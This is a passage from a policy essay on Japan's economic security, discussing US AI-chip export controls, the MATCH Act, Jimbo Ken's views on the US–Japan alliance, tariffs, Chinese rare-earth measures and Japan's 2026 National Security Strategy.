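Jimbo wrote when Washington was mainly adding restrictions. Since then it has also removed some, and it has done so without allied agreement.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration declined to enforce the system's country-by-country licence requirements for chips. But it kept the older rule on Chinese companies, and in May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent in China.

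The Bureau of Industry and Security made the main relaxation on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, the bureau had presumed it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. It now considers each application for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips on its merits. The seller must show that the sale will not delay any American order and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

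This change applies only to exports from the United States, and re-exports still face a presumption of refusal. An American supplier may therefore get a licence to sell an H200 to a company in Shanghai, while a distributor in Japan that applied to send the same chip would probably be refused. The supply conditions protect only American customers. The bureau issued the rule without prior public comment and justified it by the need for American leadership in AI.

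The change is awkward for Japan's equipment makers in another way. They have to seek licences for their machines, a requirement meant to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips, but Washington now lets Chinese companies apply to buy the finished chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up these approvals.

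At the same time, Washington has tightened other rules. A November 2026 rule aims to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced AI models on American chips in data centres abroad. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It covers re-exports and took effect on 19 November, three days after its announcement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Again, the bureau did not seek public comment first.

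Sudden reversals also burden exporters. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls on listed companies to their affiliates, so exporters had to find out who owned their customers. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Regular exchanges of the kind Jimbo proposed would give Japan at least some warning of such changes, even if it had no say in them.

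### A useful excuse, and the case for acting first

Suzuki doubts that Tokyo is simply a victim of American pressure. He calls that pressure "a good excuse" for limits on equipment exports, because it helped shareholders of companies with profitable business in China accept them. He also thinks Japan hides behind the United States too much when confronting China.

If Suzuki is right, under Jimbo's proposal a Japanese minister who had negotiated the Entity List could no longer tell Japanese companies that Washington had left no choice, or tell Beijing that Japan's rules targeted nobody. The government would have to defend each listing as its own decision. Jimbo might welcome this, since he wants Japan to take more responsibility for its defence technology. The prospect of that responsibility may also explain why Japanese governments have not pressed his demand harder.

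The American case for moving first rests partly on speed, because advance notice lets buyers stock up. There is some evidence that they did so in 2023. Japanese equipment sales to China rose between the announcement and enforcement of controls. The Netherlands let ASML keep shipping some of its restricted machines until the end of that year, and Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports of the relevant type from the Netherlands rose about sixfold once the Dutch controls began. Long negotiations over a list of named companies would carry the same risk, especially if the names leaked.

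American lawmakers also argue that controls fail when allies sell what American companies may not. They have introduced the MATCH Act in Congress to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill as introduced lists closing gaps, reducing circumvention and ensuring a level playing field among its aims. An earlier study by Hayakawa, from 2023, gives them some support. It found that after the American controls tightened, the United States and the Netherlands sold less chipmaking equipment to China, but Japan did not. Whether Japanese companies replaced American ones is less certain. The study found that Japan's sales rose by about 30 per cent after October 2022, but the estimate was only weakly significant and did not hold up in the other versions of the model.

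The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would use a deadline to get allies to agree. US agencies would have 150 days to certify that allied supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls. If those countries had not, Washington would restrict their equipment makers itself, as Stan (2026) explains in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. A later version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires a report on diplomatic efforts within 120 days. Under it, Washington would also ask allies to license the servicing of machines already installed in important Chinese factories. According to Hamamoto (2026), that version gives allies 240 days, and several of the Japanese companies in its scope earn more than 30 per cent of their revenue in China.

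European governments have responded in terms similar to Jimbo's. After ministers met on 30 November, the EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (quoted in Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). He added that Europe's controls worked and that nothing was leaking through. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that he would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law.

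The MATCH Act would weaken what bargaining power Japan has. In 2023 Washington needed Japanese and Dutch cooperation, and Tokyo could write its own control list and later win an exemption from the American rule of December 2024. Under the Act, talks would start with a penalty already written into law. Jimbo's ministerial meetings might still shape the details, but only if the American ministers had authority to compromise. In early December 2026 Congress was trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act before the end-of-year recess. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* ("US Congress Pushes MATCH Act to Widen Chip Equipment Ban, with the EU's ASML First in Line") that when the Europeans complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's own initiative.

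## Japan's position between the United States and China

In essays from 2021 and 2022, Jimbo treats China as the main source of economic coercion and the United States as the partner with which Japan should resist it. Both powers have since put economic pressure on Japan. In his later work, Jimbo still presents China as the greater danger, but he describes the United States as a less dependable ally than he had assumed in those essays.

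### What Jimbo has written since 2024

Jimbo published *The U.S. is unprepared for a multipolar world* (2024) four days before Donald Trump won a second term. He argues that voters in both American parties have lost interest in sustaining free trade and other benefits to the wider world. Meanwhile, China has been approaching the United States in military, economic and technological strength. He cites estimates that the large emerging economies will together produce more than the G7 by 2040–50, but he finds that American politicians and scholars hardly discuss how their country would live among several great powers.

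Jimbo wants Washington to encourage its allies to conduct their own diplomacy, even if they sometimes act against American ideals. An alliance that merely extends American power might be stronger against China, he writes, but its members would become slow to adapt. He adds that American officials often do not notice how uncomfortable allies are under US leadership. In 2022 he made a similar complaint about Washington's lists of restricted companies.

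Jimbo uses "autonomy" here to mean freedom to act without American direction. In Japan's economic policy, "strategic autonomy" concerns the country's supplies, and a country could have either kind of autonomy without the other.

In a September 2025 talk at the University of Toronto, Jimbo called the US–Japan alliance essential to regional stability but increasingly transactional, so that Japan has to keep contributing to hold American interest, according to the Centre for the Study of Global Japan's *Event Report*. He described Japan as competing and cooperating with China at the same time. It was doubling its defence budget to 2 per cent of GDP by 2027 and using the Economic Security Promotion Act to diversify its supplies, but it did not want to decouple from China because the two countries trade so much.

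Two months later Prime Minister Takaichi said that a crisis over Taiwan could in principle threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using force to help an ally. In *Takaichi's Strengths and the Need for 'Strategic Signaling'* (2026), Jimbo judges that the remark did not change Japanese policy. But China reacted more harshly than the prime minister's office seems to have expected, and Japan was left with fewer options. He advises the government to agree on its core positions and wording in advance, to separate statements about Taiwan from those about nuclear weapons, and to plan for how foreigners will read remarks meant for domestic voters.

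This essay addresses what triggers coercion, which his 2022 account did not. That account attributed coercion to one-sided dependence, which determines how much a cut in trade can hurt but changes too slowly to explain why pressure begins when it does. A collision at sea triggered the pressure in 2010, and a sentence in parliament triggered it in 2025. More careful language might therefore help Japan avoid some disputes, though not those in which Beijing objects to the policy itself.

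Neither essay discusses chips or AI, and the account of the Toronto talk does not mention them. In 2024 Jimbo refers to technology controls and supply chains in a single clause, as matters on which both American parties agree. In January 2026 he mentions the weaponisation of economic interdependence once, without naming a country, and does not mention tariffs. He returned to the alliance that March in "Japan and a Discretionary Superpower". Keio University's list of his papers gives its subtitle as "Alliance Management in the Second Trump Administration".

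Jimbo's later remarks make his 2022 proposal for joint talks on export controls look harder to achieve. The proposal assumed that Washington would value its allies' advice. If the alliance is transactional, Japan will have to offer something in return for a say over the export control lists.

### Tariffs and the $550 billion pledge

The Trump administration announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world in April 2025. Talks about them dominated relations between Tokyo and Washington for months, as CSIS's *Japan's Response to Trump 2.0* (2025) recounts. In July the two governments agreed on a tariff of 15 per cent on most Japanese goods, including cars, instead of the 25 per cent Trump had threatened. In return, Japan promised about $550 billion of investment in the United States.

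The dispute also weakened the Japanese government at home, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tariff Woes Raise Political and Security Concerns in Japan*. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced his resignation on 7 September. CSIS's *Sanae Takaichi* notes that, before succeeding him, Takaichi said she would uphold the agreement but hinted at further talks if some of its terms proved to be against Japan's interests.

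Part of the money will go into industries that give Japan leverage. Eiki Tagami, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics, writes in *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (2026) that the chip projects include production linked to advanced materials and to the saws that cut silicon wafers into chips. They may later extend to synthetic diamonds, a possible base material for new kinds of chip.

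Under a memorandum of September 2025, Japan and the United States share the returns on the pledged investments equally until a set amount has been recovered, after which 90 per cent goes to the United States. Japan may give up leverage as well as profit, because Tokyo can no longer use its export law to interrupt the supply once American customers can buy from a factory in their own country. The investment may make the alliance steadier while making Japan less indispensable to its most important partner.

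### Chinese pressure since 2025

China tightened its export controls on rare earths in April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, and again in October. The rules covered buyers in every country, so they also affected Japanese manufacturers.

Other measures targeted Japan alone and followed Takaichi's remark about Taiwan. In November 2025 Beijing warned its citizens against travelling to Japan. Flights between mainland China and Japan fell by about half in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who would help strengthen them. It later imposed restrictions on named Japanese organisations.

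Only some of these measures fit Jimbo's idea of weaponized interdependence as control over a supply. When China discourages tourism to Japan, it withholds customers, as it did with Australian wine. The bans on dual-use goods are closer to the 2010 rare earth case and potentially broader, because China classes several rare earths and many ordinary industrial materials as dual-use.

### Chips against rare earths

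The United States and China can each withhold something that the other cannot quickly replace. Crebo-Rediker writes in *The Broken Economic Order* that America relies disproportionately on China for rare earths, while China depends on America and its partners for advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Car and missile factories can stop production without enough rare earth magnets, and a shortage of advanced chips limits the computing power available to train and run AI models.

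Both governments tested this leverage in 2025. The United States had restricted chip sales since October 2022, and China responded to new US tariffs with rare earth controls in April and October. Washington then allowed conditional exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and China suspended its stricter rare earth controls for one year, through November 2026. Tagami considers both concessions unexpected and sees them as a sign of how much each side fears the other's restrictions.

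The order of events does not prove that Washington allowed H200 sales in exchange for rare earths. Tagami offers another possible reason, that the chip was ageing. Nvidia's newer B300 reportedly has more than twice its performance, and the generation after that was expected to reach 3.5 to five times the B300's, or at least seven times the H200's. Washington could therefore allow sales of the older chip and keep a wide lead. Beijing also seemed reluctant to depend on the H200, and reportedly limited the use of imported ones to applications under government control so that Chinese companies would keep developing their own chips.

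Using this kind of leverage also weakens it, because it gives the other side a reason to find a substitute. In its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan, China had already identified its reliance on imported chips as a weakness. By 2023 it was reportedly mass-producing 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, and in December 2025 reports described a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. But Tagami judges that chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind the H200. Chinese rare earths may be technically easier to replace, since other countries have deposits, but Japan's experience after 2010 shows how readily buyers return to cheap Chinese supplies.

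Japan needs China's rare earths and makes some of the equipment that China lacks, but it took no part in the negotiations between China and the United States. China eased its general rare earth controls for the benefit of the United States and, within the same year, imposed its dual-use bans on Japan. A truce between the two powers therefore gives Japan limited protection.

Tokyo could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or materials in return. But Japanese companies would lose a large market, and Beijing would have one more reason to replace them as suppliers.

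### The 2026 National Security Strategy

In early December 2026, Japan's government was revising the National Security Strategy, its main statement of foreign and defence policy, along with two defence documents. It aimed to finish all three on 18 December.

Officials had described an outline of the strategy in November. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (2026) reported that the outline lists six changes in Japan's surroundings, including advances in AI and the weaponisation of the economy, the latter prompted by China's mineral controls. The government wants to build up diplomacy, defence, the economy, technology, information and skilled people together, and it hopes that defence spending and economic growth will reinforce each other. It also plans to use development aid for economic security.

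The main new idea for trade is "collective resilience", which officials presented to a Liberal Democratic Party meeting on 11 November. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), Japan would build supply chains for energy, food and other goods with its allies and with emerging and developing countries, and would work with other states on AI and quantum technology. The Star (2026), in *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy*, summarises the purpose as relying less on China for minerals, energy and food.

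Rare earths show why countries might do better as a group than alone. A new mine outside China needs customers who will keep buying when Chinese prices fall. Japan alone may be too small a market to keep several mines open, while a group of countries could share the extra cost and lend each other supplies from their stockpiles in an emergency. But each member would still be tempted to buy the cheaper Chinese product and leave the others to support the mine.

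Jimbo said in Toronto that the Free and Open Indo-Pacific, Japan's regional strategy since 2016, had lasted because it excluded nobody and let each country adapt it to its own interests. He called the 2023 version, which lists 51 items of cooperation to choose from, "bazaar diplomacy". Developing countries that trade heavily with China may accept help with ports or food supplies on those terms, but they will be warier of a scheme that Tokyo openly presents as a defence against Chinese pressure.

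The economic part of the draft also draws on Ukraine, which has kept civilian life going by quickly repairing roads and power stations after Russian attacks. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), citing the Sankei newspaper, reports that the government wants industries that can recover as quickly and switch suppliers when a foreign country restricts exports. It would strengthen shipping, protect data centres and continuously assess risks with private companies.

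The same draft keeps the aims of autonomy and indispensability and adds "AI sovereignty", the ability to use AI without depending too much on other countries. In AI, Japan depends more on the United States than on China, because American companies supply most of the leading models and design most of the advanced chips that Japan uses. The government nevertheless plans to declare its aim of making Japan the leading AI nation after those two, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). In defence, Japan is moving closer to Washington and plans to strengthen the two countries' joint capabilities to stop an attacker, according to Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy*.

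Meng Mingming, a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV that the strategy amounts to a new system of national mobilisation for war. He ignores the Chinese export controls that helped to prompt the strategy. He also warns that Japan will damage its own economy by treating so much of it as a security matter. The economists Armstrong and Urata raise a similar objection.

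### Reinforcing the alliance or preparing for its decline

In *The Two Logics Driving Japan's Security Policy*, Ryo Sahashi (2026), a Japanese scholar of international politics, attributes a decade of policy to Japan's wish to keep the United States engaged in the region and to fill the gaps when American attention goes elsewhere, as it did during the Iran war. Sahashi sees no move away from Washington in these policies. On this account, Japan's own satellites, cyber defences and long-range missiles make it a more useful ally. The investment pledges serve the same end by economic means.

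The timing supports him, because Japan decided on its large increase in defence spending at the end of 2022, while Biden was US president, so fear of Trump cannot explain it. For over a decade, Washington had expected Japan to carry more of the burden, and Tokyo worried that the American presence would become less secure if Japan refused.

A policy brief from CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, calls much the same behaviour hedging. Japan relies on the United States while it strengthens its own defences, gathers more partners and avoids open confrontation with Washington. As long as the United States stays engaged, this explanation and Sahashi's lead to nearly the same policy. If it withdrew, a hedging Japan would be more willing to seek a separate accommodation with China, while the Japan Sahashi describes would try to hold the existing order together.

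Jimbo is closer to Sahashi. He wants allies to bring the results of their independent diplomacy back to the alliance, and he proposes no substitute for the alliance. But he accepts more disagreement with Washington than Sahashi does, and this matters for technology. A government that wants above all to keep America engaged has reason to accept an export rule it dislikes in return for protection, while Jimbo's position gives it a reason to argue against the rule. So far Tokyo has mostly behaved as Sahashi would expect, adopting equipment controls in 2023 that Washington had asked for and keeping to the investment agreement.

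*The Era of Economic Security Is Over* is a 4 December 2026 report by Paul Nadeau, a visiting fellow at the Institute of Geoeconomics, which is part of Jimbo's Asia Pacific Initiative. Some recent events fit the title. Japan's 2022 policy treated export controls and supply rules as protection against a hostile power. Since then, Washington and Beijing have relaxed controls while bargaining with each other, and Japan has promised investment to get lower tariffs from the United States, its own protector. If governments can trade a restriction away for commercial gain, it is harder to believe that the restriction serves security.

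But the dependencies remain. Crebo-Rediker expects governments to keep reducing them after Trump leaves office, because America's reliance on Chinese minerals and Europe's former reliance on Russian gas have shown the danger. Tokyo is planning on the same assumption, since its draft strategy makes economic security a foundation of national security.
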